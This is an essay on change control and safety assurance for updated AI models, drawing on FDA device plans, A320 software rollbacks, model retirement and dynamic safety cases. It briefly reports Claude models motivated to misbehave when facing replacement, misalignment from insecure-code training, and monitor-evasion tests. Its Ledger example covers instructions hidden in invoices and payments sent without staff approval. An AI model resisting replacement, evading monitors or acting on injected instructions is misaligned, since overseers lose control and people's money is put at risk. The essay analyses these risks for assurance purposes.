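Suppose a company sells software like the feeding-tube detector, which moves suspicious X-rays to the front of a radiologist's queue. The software originally caught 90% of misplaced tubes and correctly cleared 88% of the other images on machines from two manufacturers. Its authorised plan lets the company extend the software to another manufacturer's machines and retrain it on their images.

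The plan allows a loss of three percentage points in misplaced tubes caught and five in images correctly cleared. The first margin is narrower because a missed tube could send liquid food into a patient's lungs. The company tests the retrained model on 400 images of misplaced tubes and 1,000 of correctly placed ones from the new machines. It also runs the original and retrained models on the same 400 images of misplaced tubes from the old machines. If the retrained model misses $b$ tubes that the original caught and catches $c$ that the original missed, out of $n$ images, the largest loss reasonably compatible with the data is

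$$\frac{b-c}{n}+1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{(b+c)-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

The table gives invented results for two attempts. The figure in brackets, which allows for chance at 95% confidence, is the one that must meet the limit.

| Test | Limit | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced tubes caught, new machines | At least 87% | 91.0% (88.6%) | 90.5% (88.1%) |
| Other images cleared, new machines | At least 83% | 88.0% (86.3%) | 87.5% (85.8%) |
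| Loss in misplaced tubes caught, old machines | At most 3 points | 2.0 points (4.3) | 0.5 points (2.2) |

The first attempt does well on the new machines but fails on the old ones. It misses 20 tubes that the original caught and catches 12 that the original missed. The average loss of two points is within the limit, but the data can't rule out a loss of more than four. A company that tested only on the new machines would have released this version and made the software worse for its existing customers.

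Under the FDA's guidance, the company must record the failure and keep the change out of the product. It may repeat the tests if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted batch of test images. Here the change failed because images from the new machines made up too much of the training data. If the plan allows the company to vary the mix of training images, it can retrain and test again on fresh images, as in the second attempt. Otherwise, it would have to change the plan.

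A good plan would also limit the number of attempts. If a company trained ten versions, each with a true loss of exactly three points, and tested each on a separate set of images, it would have a 40% chance of getting at least one past the last test by luck.

### Leaving the plan

A company that released the first attempt anyway would be deviating from its plan. The FDA says this would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the agency could seize the product or ask a court to stop sales. But a company can choose not to carry out a planned change, or send the FDA an ordinary submission instead.

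Changing the plan itself usually needs a new authorisation, because a maker that could edit its own acceptance criteria would not really be constrained by them. The FDA's letter of authorisation names the plan's title and version number, so the plan also becomes a configuration item. If the FDA and the maker can't agree on a plan, the maker can withdraw the plan and the FDA may still authorise the device.

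Section 515C also requires a company that uses an updated device as its predicate to compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. When the original maker files a later submission, the FDA wants a summary of the changes already made under the plan but does not intend to review them again.

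These plans depend on the maker running its tests honestly and competently, because the FDA approves the method and does not see each result before release. The NRC's proposal to approve a company's process for validating its models requires similar trust. For a high-risk device, the FDA must refuse a plan if the maker's manufacturing controls break the agency's quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it can withhold clearance for such a failure only if the failure is substantially likely to present a serious risk to health. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, tests and performance requirements, but makers can leave out trade secrets, so a hospital may not learn exactly what an update had to pass.

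### Different rules in different countries

In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, finalised a common description of these plans, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. It has the same three parts as the FDA's guidance. Under its principles, plans should be bounded, transparent, based on risk and evidence, and designed for the product's whole life. The American, Canadian and British regulators had agreed on the same principles in 2023.

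*IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) presents the IMDRF document as help for regulators who are developing their own rules. The document isn't binding, and it describes large differences between countries. Some do not accept predetermined change control plans at all. Others may let makers edit a plan slightly without a new authorisation, or may forbid versions adapted to one hospital. Countries also disagree about which changes need a submission.

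Japan has had a comparable scheme, called IDATEN, since 2020. The EU AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance will help makers of high-risk systems once their duties under the Act apply, but medical devices must also comply with the EU's separate device law. British and American officials discussed new frameworks for generative AI at an industry conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

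The company with the feeding-tube detector might therefore release its second attempt in the United States while it waits for approval elsewhere. Its status accounting would have to show which version each country has, and a hospital comparing results with a foreign partner would need to check that both used the same version.

According to the IMDRF document, a plan makes a submission slower to prepare and harder to review, which could delay a launch. The document suggests that a maker can avoid this by leaving the plan out of the first submission and adding it when the device first needs a change. By then, the maker also knows more about which changes the device will need.

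### What a plan takes for granted

The feeding-tube detector suits a PCCP because it has one intended use, its maker knows what kinds of changes it will want to make, and a radiologist can usually tell whether an answer was right. A general-purpose language model has none of these advantages. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists how the FDA thinks devices built on generative AI differ: they may accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks, answer similar prompts differently, and change when somebody updates the underlying model.

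In the intensive-care monitor example, the maker retrained the model to detect instability better and found that it could now also predict instability. The FDA requires a submission because the maker wants to advertise the prediction and the plan contains no method for testing it. This approach works for a device whose risks depend mainly on what its maker tells doctors to use it for. But a language model that learns to find flaws in other companies' software is dangerous whether or not its developer mentions that ability in the product description.

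Side effects of a change are a further obstacle. The FDA asks makers to retest specifications that a change might affect. For the feeding-tube detector, this means checking the old machines and perhaps a few groups of patients. But training a language model on insecure code altered its answers to questions unrelated to code, so nobody could have listed in advance every test that was needed. A plan for Letters could set a firm limit on unsafe doses and still allow an update that damaged some behaviour the plan didn't cover.

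A maker can reduce the problem by giving the model less to do. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a device with a language model that works under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. With this design, a new language model could still misunderstand a patient or explain something badly, but it wouldn't change the protocol's rules. The maker could write fairly specific tests for those errors.

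### When another company changes the model

Many device makers will build on someone else's model. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, the FDA asks how these makers should detect and respond to changes in that model. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposal, and it doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

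The FDA would evaluate the finished device as configured for real use, not the underlying model alone. The device maker therefore remains responsible for a part it may not control. If the provider updates the model, the maker could repeat the original benchmark tests to check whether the device still meets the same standards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a range of ways to handle changes, from a note in the maker's own quality system to prior authorisation. PCCPs are one option for changes the maker can anticipate.

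An ordinary PCCP probably could not cover replacing a hosted model with its successor. The plan should describe specific changes and explain how the device maker will retrain the model, but the model's provider does the training and may disclose little about it. Under the plan, the device maker should also keep test data out of the training data. It can do this for its own fine-tuning, but it can't tell whether the provider's training data contains a public medical benchmark, so it would need to test on recent, private cases.

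Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as ways to deal with updates. A contract could require the provider to give notice and keep the old snapshot available for a fixed period. A technical control might block an unrecognised model version, though it would miss a change made under the same name. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect unexpected changes to a cloud provider's model. The inexpensive tests that Chauvin and colleagues developed could help detect such changes, but a device maker can't use them to determine whether patients are still safe.

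The FDA also suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model developer would give the FDA confidential information, which a device maker could, with permission, refer to in its own submission. According to Innolitics, the FDA's list of possible contents includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different patient groups, and commitments to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out that filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use.

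A master file could spare a provider from revealing its secrets to every customer, and the FDA would no longer have to piece together what it knows about one model from many submissions. It would help less with daily change control, because a device maker couldn't use the contents to decide which tests to repeat if they stayed confidential. The provider would also have to keep the file up to date, or the FDA might rely on an outdated description of the model when reviewing a device. The paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A hospital or device maker that buys in large volumes may have more influence than a voluntary scheme, because it can make notice of updates a condition of purchase.

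### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents both device makers and the companies that supply their models, whose interests may conflict over who should pay for retesting after an update.

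One of the paper's most important questions is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly that it should. A study before release examines one version of the model, frozen months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues through every later version and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the answer because it helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, but its point about frozen versions is right.

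Monitoring finds errors only after the device has made them. Suppose a device gives 10,000 answers a month, and an update causes a dangerous error in one answer per thousand. About ten patients would get a dangerous answer in the first month. If independent clinicians checked a random sample of 500 answers, they would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one. A test on 3,000 representative cases before release would have had a 95% chance of revealing the problem.

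The FDA's paper includes an option, shadow deployment, that combines some of the advantages of both. The new version processes real patients' cases while clinicians continue to rely on the old one, and the maker records the new answers without showing them to anyone providing care. This tests the new version on current cases before it can harm anyone. But it works for a hosted model only while the provider keeps both versions running. With a two-week overlap, the device above would produce about 4,700 pairs of answers, and at five minutes per pair, clinicians would need almost 400 hours to review them.

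## Making urgent fixes and rolling back

Clinicians can spend 400 hours comparing a planned update with the current version if the current version is safe to use in the meantime. If the current version is already giving dangerous answers, more patients receive them each day the comparison continues.

### The risks of leaving a design alone

A design can become less safe even though nobody changes it, most simply when engineers discover a fault after approval. The elevator aileron computer (ELAC) on Airbus A320-family aircraft moves the surfaces that tilt the aircraft up, down and sideways. An older FAA order, published by the US Department of Transportation, made airlines upgrade this computer because a newer version was better at detecting blocked angle sensors. Under a strict freeze on changes, airlines would have kept flying with the known weakness.

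Attackers also learn, so risk can grow even when a product stays the same. An earlier FDA guidance document, copied by Innolitics, cites the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospital systems and medical devices around the world. The FDA now warns that once a maker stops supplying security updates, the risk to users can be expected to grow over time. Similarly, once someone publishes a prompt that gets past a language model's filter, anyone can use that prompt until the provider changes something.

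The conditions of use can also change. If a medicines regulator halves the maximum dose of a drug for patients with kidney disease, a letter that states the old maximum becomes dangerous overnight.

None of this makes hurried changes safe. Suppose a fault makes Letters draft $r$ unsafe doses a day, and a full retest of the fix takes $T$ days. A fix released immediately has a probability $q$ of adding a new fault, which would cause $s$ unsafe drafts a day for the $d$ days it takes the maker to notice and reverse it. If the full retest would have caught the new fault, releasing early does less expected harm when

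$$q\,s\,d < r\,T.$$

If a fault causes two unsafe drafts a day and retesting the fix takes 14 days, waiting for the retest results in 28 unsafe drafts. If the fix has a 5% chance of causing 20 unsafe drafts a day, releasing it early results in an expected 3 when the maker can reverse it within three days, but 30 when that takes a month. The case for releasing early therefore depends heavily on good monitoring and a working way to roll back the fix.

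### Emergency orders for aircraft

An airworthiness directive is a legally enforceable rule that the FAA issues when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft or one of its parts. The agency normally asks for public comments first. If airlines must act in less than 60 days, it can adopt the rule at once and take comments afterwards, as the FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains. In the most urgent cases, it sends emergency directives directly to owners, and each is binding on receipt. AviationPros' *What's an Emergency Airworthiness Directive?* (2024) counts only four in 2023.

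In 2025, a JetBlue A320 briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots. Airbus's analysis suggested that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need, and the company asked for changes to around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA issued emergency directives. These required airlines to replace version L104 of the elevator aileron computer (ELAC) with L103+ before the next flight of any aircraft in an affected configuration.

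For newer aircraft, the fix essentially rolled back a recent software update and took a few hours at most, while some older aircraft needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. AirAsia finished the rollback on its operational fleet within 24 hours, according to Nation Thailand's *AirAsia completes Airbus A320 software rollback within 24 hours under EASA directive*. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of labour for each of about 550 American aircraft.

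Good configuration records made this speed possible. The directive identified the faulty and acceptable computers, so a mechanic could tell whether an aircraft had a faulty one and what to replace it with. Because acceptable computers already existed, nobody had to write and certify new flight software over a weekend. The directive also prohibited airlines from reinstalling L104.

The fuller review came later. The FAA published its directive as a rule in January 2026 and took comments until 19 February. EASA consulted on a revision in April and issued it in July. The revision, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), keeps the original requirement but clarifies which computers are affected, accepts suitable versions other than L103+, and requires airlines to amend the flight manual. The emergency order's imprecision took months to correct, but that seems acceptable because the order removed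 the danger in a day or two.

### Security patches for medical devices

The FDA sorts security flaws by how easily someone could exploit them and how badly a patient could be hurt. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the FDA calls it "controlled". The table combines the FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use with its February 2026 guidance.

| | Controlled risk | Uncontrolled risk |
|---|---|---|
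| Example | Malware collects browsing data but doesn't affect the device's safety | A stranger could reprogram a pacemaker |
| When the maker must supply a patch | On a regular, justified cycle | As soon as possible, outside the cycle |
| FDA review before release | Typically none | Only if the change itself calls for a submission |
| Reporting afterwards | Annual report, for high-risk devices | Report to the FDA, unless the maker meets four conditions |

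The FDA waives the separate report on an uncontrolled risk if the maker knows of no deaths or serious injuries, warns customers within 30 days, distributes a validated fix within 60 days, and shares what it knows through an industry group. The warning must describe any temporary protection. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker tells hospitals to disconnect a device from their networks until the patch is ready.

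Even an urgent fix has to pass tests showing that it works and doesn't expose patients to other risks. A security change that significantly affects the rest of the device, such as a new operating system, may still need a submission to the FDA. For high-risk devices, the annual report should compare the patched device with the version the FDA last approved and explain why the maker thought no submission was necessary. A reviewer can then challenge that judgement, though the patch may have been in use for months by then.

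### Choosing a fix for an AI service

When a pharmacist reports that Letters is recommending unsafe doses of one drug, the maker should stop the harm before it looks for the cause. It can switch off drafting for that drug and let clinicians write those letters themselves, much as a hospital can unplug a vulnerable device. Someone with the authority to do this must be on duty.

The maker then has four main ways to restore the service.

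| Response | Suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Add a filter | Harm with a recognisable form, such as a dose above a limit | Misses reworded cases, or blocks correct letters |
| Edit the system prompt | Behaviour that instructions can reliably change | Conflicts with other instructions or causes a new error |
| Return to the old version | Harm that began with a recent update | Brings back faults that the update had fixed |
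| Retrain the model | Harm in the weights, with no good version to return to | Takes longest, and can change unrelated behaviour |

A hurried prompt edit deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Prompt edits are tempting because they take minutes, but they have caused trouble in both Claude Code and Grok. Suppose the maker adds the line "Never state a dose above 5 mg." For a patient whose doctor has prescribed 7.5 mg, the model might now write 5 mg, which looks plausible. A filter that held back any letter with a dose above 5 mg would have caused a delay instead of a wrong dose.

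If the trouble started with an update, returning to the old version is usually best, because that version has a record in service. A prompt edit can limit the harm in the meantime, as OpenAI tried with GPT-4o. Retraining can follow, with the full set of tests.

A temporary fix should have an expiry date. When it expires, somebody has to run the tests the maker skipped and decide whether to keep the fix, improve it or remove it. Removal needs testing too, because the fix may be hiding a second fault, as Anthropic's workaround did. The maker should also count how often it uses the emergency route, because using it every week means the route has become a way around ordinary change control.

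### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the provider gives a new version to a small share of users and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service gives a million answers a day, and a fix introduces a fault that makes one answer in 1,000 harmful. At 1% of traffic, the new version gives about ten harmful answers a day, compared with 1,000 at full release.

When an urgent fix is first released to 1% of traffic, the other 99% still has the old fault. If the system gives a million answers a day and the fault affects one in 500, that 99% produces about 1,980 harmful answers a day. The stages of the release should therefore last hours, and the users most at risk from the old fault should get the fix early. But a short stage can miss rare problems. If the fix introduced a fault that affected one answer in 50,000, there would be an 82% chance that it didn't occur at all in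 a day at 1% of traffic.

Aviation regulators didn't roll out the A320 fix in stages, which was reasonable because the fix mostly restored software that had already been used in flight. A newly trained AI model has no record of prior use.

Letters drafts only about 550 letters a day, so 1% would be five or six. Its maker would do better to start with one or two clinics where a pharmacist checks every draft. A provider can also stage access by type of user. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced two tiers of access to its cybersecurity models for approved defenders and advised most of them to start with the lower one.

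### What a rollback needs

To roll back an update, the maker needs the old weights, adapters, prompts, filters, tool definitions, settings and serving code, stored together as one release. Restoring only the old weights while leaving the new prompt in place creates an untested configuration. The maker may have good reason to mix versions, such as keeping a new filter that blocks a known attack, but it should test that combination in advance.

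The stored release also has to run, and old code may depend on libraries or chips that the host has since replaced. A commenter in *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says that installing all the software retired models depend on might not be cheap, even if the computation is. The maker can check that the previous release still works by restoring it every few months, running its regression tests and timing the process. The maker also needs enough spare computing capacity to serve all users from the old version.

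Rolling back the software doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose a faulty release of Letters runs for four days and drafts 2,200 letters. It also saves notes that give the wrong dose for 40 patients. After the rollback, the old model reads those notes and repeats the error. If the software had labelled each note with the release that wrote it, the maker could set aside all the notes from the faulty release in one step.

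Clinics can't recall letters they have already posted, so the maker has to tell them which patients to contact. Agents make mistakes harder to undo because they can delete files, pay invoices or change other companies' records. Software can make some mistakes reversible by keeping deleted files for 30 days and holding outgoing messages for an hour. An agent running on a new release should have to ask a person before doing anything irreversible.

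### When the provider retires the old version

A customer of a hosted model can return to an old version only while the provider still offers it. The table shows the minimum notice that OpenAI and Anthropic (in *Model deprecations*) promise before retiring a model from their own APIs.

| Models | Minimum notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
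| OpenAI, specialised and image models | 3 months | `gpt-image-2`: 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | `gpt-5.5-cyber-preview`: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models on shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. It gave only three months' notice for the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, half the usual minimum for generally available models, and didn't explain why in its list of retirements.

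A company that offers another developer's model in its own product can retire the model before the developer does. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its Copilot programming assistant 25 days' notice, although OpenAI was to keep the model in its API for another seven months. Amazon and Google also set their own retirement dates for Claude models on their platforms.

People who use chat products get less protection. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT without notice (Willison, 2025). After complaints, the company restored GPT-4o, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" of any later retirement. Despite that promise, OpenAI (2026) gave only 15 days' notice when it announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, though business customers could keep it in their custom assistants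 until April.

Providers retire models because serving them is expensive. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served. The company promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as it exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and keeps the transcript. One reason for these commitments is safety, because in tests some Claude models were motivated to misbehave when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

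Zvi writes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps go beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Anthropic could still restore an old model, but the steps don't give customers access to it, and the promise doesn't mention old filters or serving code. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but has kept it available to paid users, and to API customers on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic doesn't promise to do the same for other models.

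### Moving a validated product to a new model

A customer who has validated a product on a retiring model has to repeat much of that work, and the new model may well be worse at something. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, said it was impossible to prevent regressions on every use or prompt, especially when developers had tuned their prompts to an older model's quirks. One developer complains in *Request for GPT‑4.1 Access*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that GPT-5 was slower and often went off topic. That is a single account, but a new model can be better for customers on average and still make one customer's product worse.

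Parts of a validated configuration may have no equivalent on the replacement model. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject non-default temperatures, so a customer who tested Opus 4.5 at temperature zero can't use that setting on its recommended replacement, Opus 5.5. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with their base models. It will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4.1 shuts down, so a customer with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 may have to prompt a different model instead.

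The recommended replacement can also change. *Clarification needed*, a forum thread about the retirement of GPT-5 mini, reproduces an earlier version of OpenAI's list, which recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5. By November the list recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead. Customers who had started testing GPT-5.5 could continue, but they had to weigh that against having to migrate again sooner.

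Sixty days is tight for a medical product. If a pharmacist needs 200 hours to compare two sets of 6,100 answers, the comparison takes five working weeks and leaves about three and a half to fix any problems and test again. The maker should also switch before the deadline, while it can still go back to the old model. If it switches on day 40, it has 20 days to do so. Before the shutdown, it should run the old model on a large set of recent requests and save the answers, because it won't be able to generate more afterward.

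A maker that runs published weights on its own computers can keep an old model for as long as it likes, but it must itself find and fix security flaws in the serving software.

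## A versioning scheme under which assurance could carry over

A customer who moves a product to a new model usually has to start its safety testing again, because the model's version number doesn't show which old results still apply. Programmers have a convention for numbering versions that shows whether an update could break their own code. A change from 2.3 to 3.0 means the code may stop working, while a change from 2.3 to 2.4 means it should keep working. A similar scheme for safety evidence would need to include more than a version number.

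### One identifier for the whole system

A safety claim is of little use to someone who can't tell which system it describes. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a claim "bound" if its identifier reliably leads to the configuration that somebody tested. Let $r(i;c)$ be the configuration a user reaches through identifier $i$ in circumstances $c$, such as a particular date, region or account. A claim about configuration $s$ is bound over a range of circumstances $C$ if

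$$r(i;c)=s\quad\text{for every } c \text{ in } C.$$

An unbound claim may be perfectly true of the system the evaluators tested, but nobody can be sure of finding that system again.

Even dated snapshots can fail this test. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 "system fingerprint" codes. The four names that were dated snapshots each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers, so many of the differences may be harmless. An identifier that changes with every server is also hard to use, because customers can't retest each time it changes.

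Two levels of identifier would avoid this. A hash would identify the exact configuration, covering every item in it, including weights, prompts, filters, tools and serving code. A release name would cover all the configurations that the developer has shown to be equivalent for a stated safety claim, much as a car's software identification number stays the same until an update affects the car's approval.

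*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Replicate, a company that hosts models, already identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version they ask for. The paper also examines nine companies that serve their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none let an outsider confirm that the model answering requests was the one tested. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports scores for "gpt-5-thinking" without specifying which dated snapshot that is.

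The identifier also has to cover the filters in each place the model runs. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. During that period, a claim that relied on the filters could be true of the public service but not of the contractors' version of the same model.

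### Evidence with its conditions attached

Each release needs a declared range of use, meaning the tasks, users and tools for which the developer claims it is safe. As with the acceptable pressures for the cooling-water pump, a customer with a new use can check whether it falls inside the range before asking for new analysis. Some published assessments already have simpler limits, such as a cutoff date. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers the situation as of 15 July, before the release of Opus 5.

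Test results need similar labels. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state which of the tested versions were identical to the released one and which safeguards were switched on. If none was identical, the developer should estimate how much the tested versions differ in capability from the released one. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the evaluations used the final snapshot, but that some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. The highest score is a cautious estimate of danger, but it can't serve as a baseline for the next release because it isn't tied to any one version.

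Evidence can also become outdated while the model stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A label should therefore include the range of ability over which a test can tell a stronger model from a weaker one.

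### Triggers set before the update

If a developer decides how serious a change is only after making it, a deadline or a good benchmark score can influence the decision. Abraham and Bucknall propose three classes of change with consequences fixed in advance. A large shift in capability or refusals would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Any change to a component such as a filter or system prompt would require a public log entry within a set time. They give no firm thresholds and acknowledge that providers might tune their models to the fixed prompts.

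Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report comes closer to a working example. It lists the claims its conclusions depend on and, for each claim, a change that would put it in doubt. The table gives four of these claims.

| Claim | Change that would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Every widely used model has had an alignment audit | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model |
| Staff can see much of what the model does | A risky deployment visible to fewer than 25 technical staff |
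| Safeguards outside the model still work | A score above 60% on a test of completing a harmful side task unnoticed |
| Progress is gradual | Five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the previous model |

The last trigger compares each update only with the one before it. Three updates in a row could each use four times as many episodes as the previous one, a 64-fold increase overall, without setting it off. Anthropic avoids this problem in its trigger for better reasoning, which compares every new model with Claude Opus 4.6. A versioning scheme needs a fixed reference like this throughout, because comparisons with the latest version alone can hide a gradual decline.

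Anthropic exempts small "patch" runs from a new audit if they use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation and there is good reason to expect no substantial change in the relevant behaviour. The second condition has to be the main safeguard, because a run as small as the insecure-code training that left GPT-4o misaligned would very probably fall below 5%.

Assurance has carried over between real models in this way at least once. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and listed similar conditions in it. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met the conditions and needed no new report, but that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not meet them. The scheme therefore led to different results for different updates, as it should, although Anthropic made the judgements itself.

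### Notice and outside checks

Customers can act on a trigger only if they hear about it. DeepSeek's model name `deepseek-chat` pointed to ten successive releases over nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of the nine providers flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. A useful notice would name the old and new releases and list the claims that no longer hold. Anthropic did something like this in June 2026, after changing some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards. It revised the published card and listed each passage it had altered.

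Outsiders need to be able to test the developer's conclusions, because a label can be wrong. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined one part of the February 2026 Risk Report and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." One of its objections was that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the level of risk. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they studied have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. They recommend legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing.

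### Dynamic safety cases

In a dynamic safety case, software records what each claim depends on and marks the claim for review when any of that changes. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits the idea to Denney and colleagues. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) applies it to frontier AI, proposing a management system that combines arguments a computer can check with "safety performance indicators", which are measurements tied to particular claims.

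Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a beginner carry out a cyberattack. The developer cites a low test score as evidence and assumes that testers used the best scaffolding available. If someone publishes better scaffolding, or the score on a monthly repeat of the test exceeds a set limit, the software flags this claim and every broader claim that relies on it. The person responsible then has to supply new evidence, narrow the claim or withdraw it.

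Researchers have built parts of such systems, mostly for machines that are easier to describe than a language model. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) presents a framework for autonomous systems. Engineers mark, at the design stage, the claims that will need later evidence or monitoring, and they start with those claims after a software change. A computer repeats the mathematical checks that take little computing, and people review the claims with the highest stakes. The framework relies on a formal model of how the system behaves, and nobody has such a model for the internal workings of a large language model.

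The subjective logic method deals with the data that arrive between updates. Subjective logic divides an assessor's opinion of a claim into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, where

$$b+d+u=1.$$

Good monitoring results move weight from uncertainty to belief, and failures add to disbelief. The assessor can therefore distinguish an untested claim from one with mixed results, even though a single figure of 50% could describe both.

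*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case for a language model that is designed to remain valid through daily updates. A hypothetical developer retrains the model and its filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks. A red team (people paid to get past the safeguards) keeps working after release. The developer uses the time the team needs to estimate how much harm users could do, then forecasts that risk a month ahead. The safety claim holds as long as the forecast stays below a limit and the developer can fix any problem within a month. The argument doesn't refer to any particular version, so a new version doesn't by itself invalidate it. But the claim would fail if real attackers were much better than the red team or if a fix took longer than a month.

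Lee and colleagues offer a template for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The template requires a documented change procedure, a comparison with the previous version, indicators within set limits and a record of approval. Their case study tried out a different template, one for comparing an AI system with the human process it replaces. The update template also allows "no statistically significant degradation" as evidence, but a developer could get that result just by running a small test.

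*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that AI tools may select, summarise or even produce the evidence in a safety case, and that updates may come too fast for people to maintain the case by hand. Automating the maintenance could make the first problem worse. More basically, software can trace only the dependencies that someone has recorded. Every claim about what a model will write depends on its weights, so all those claims need review after each training update. Tracing dependencies therefore saves work mainly on claims that don't depend on the weights, such as claims about who may log in.

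### Screening one update from start to finish

Suppose the maker of Letters also sells clinics an assistant called Ledger. Release 2.0 reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders and prepares a list of payments, which a member of staff then makes. Release 2.1 combines three changes:

- reinforcement learning that rewards Ledger for closing invoices without help from staff
- a new system prompt that tells it to settle routine invoices without asking
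- a tool that can send payments of up to $500

The maker first compares the two lists of configuration items. The weights, system prompt and tools differ, but the hashes of the filters and serving code match. Its dynamic safety case then marks the claims that depend on the changed items. The claim "Only clinic staff can open the clinic's records" depends on the login code, so it stands. "Ledger ignores instructions hidden in an invoice" depends on the weights and prompt, so it needs new evidence. "No money leaves until a member of staff pays" is now false, so the maker has to withdraw it.

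Next, the maker asks eight questions adapted from the nuclear criteria. The adaptation is an illustration, and no regulator uses it. The table also shows the answers if the maker released the new weights alone.

| Could the update... | All three changes | New weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Make a known error, such as a wrong match, more than minimally more frequent? | Needs tests | Needs tests |
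| Make a safeguard more likely to fail? | Needs tests for the model, analysis for the filter code | The same |
| Make a known error more harmful? | Yes: a wrong match can now send money | No, if staff still check the list |
| Make a safeguard's failure more harmful? | Yes: Ledger may pay a forged invoice before anyone sees it | No, if staff still check the list |
| Create a new type of accident? | Yes: money could go to an account that nobody chose | No sound answer |
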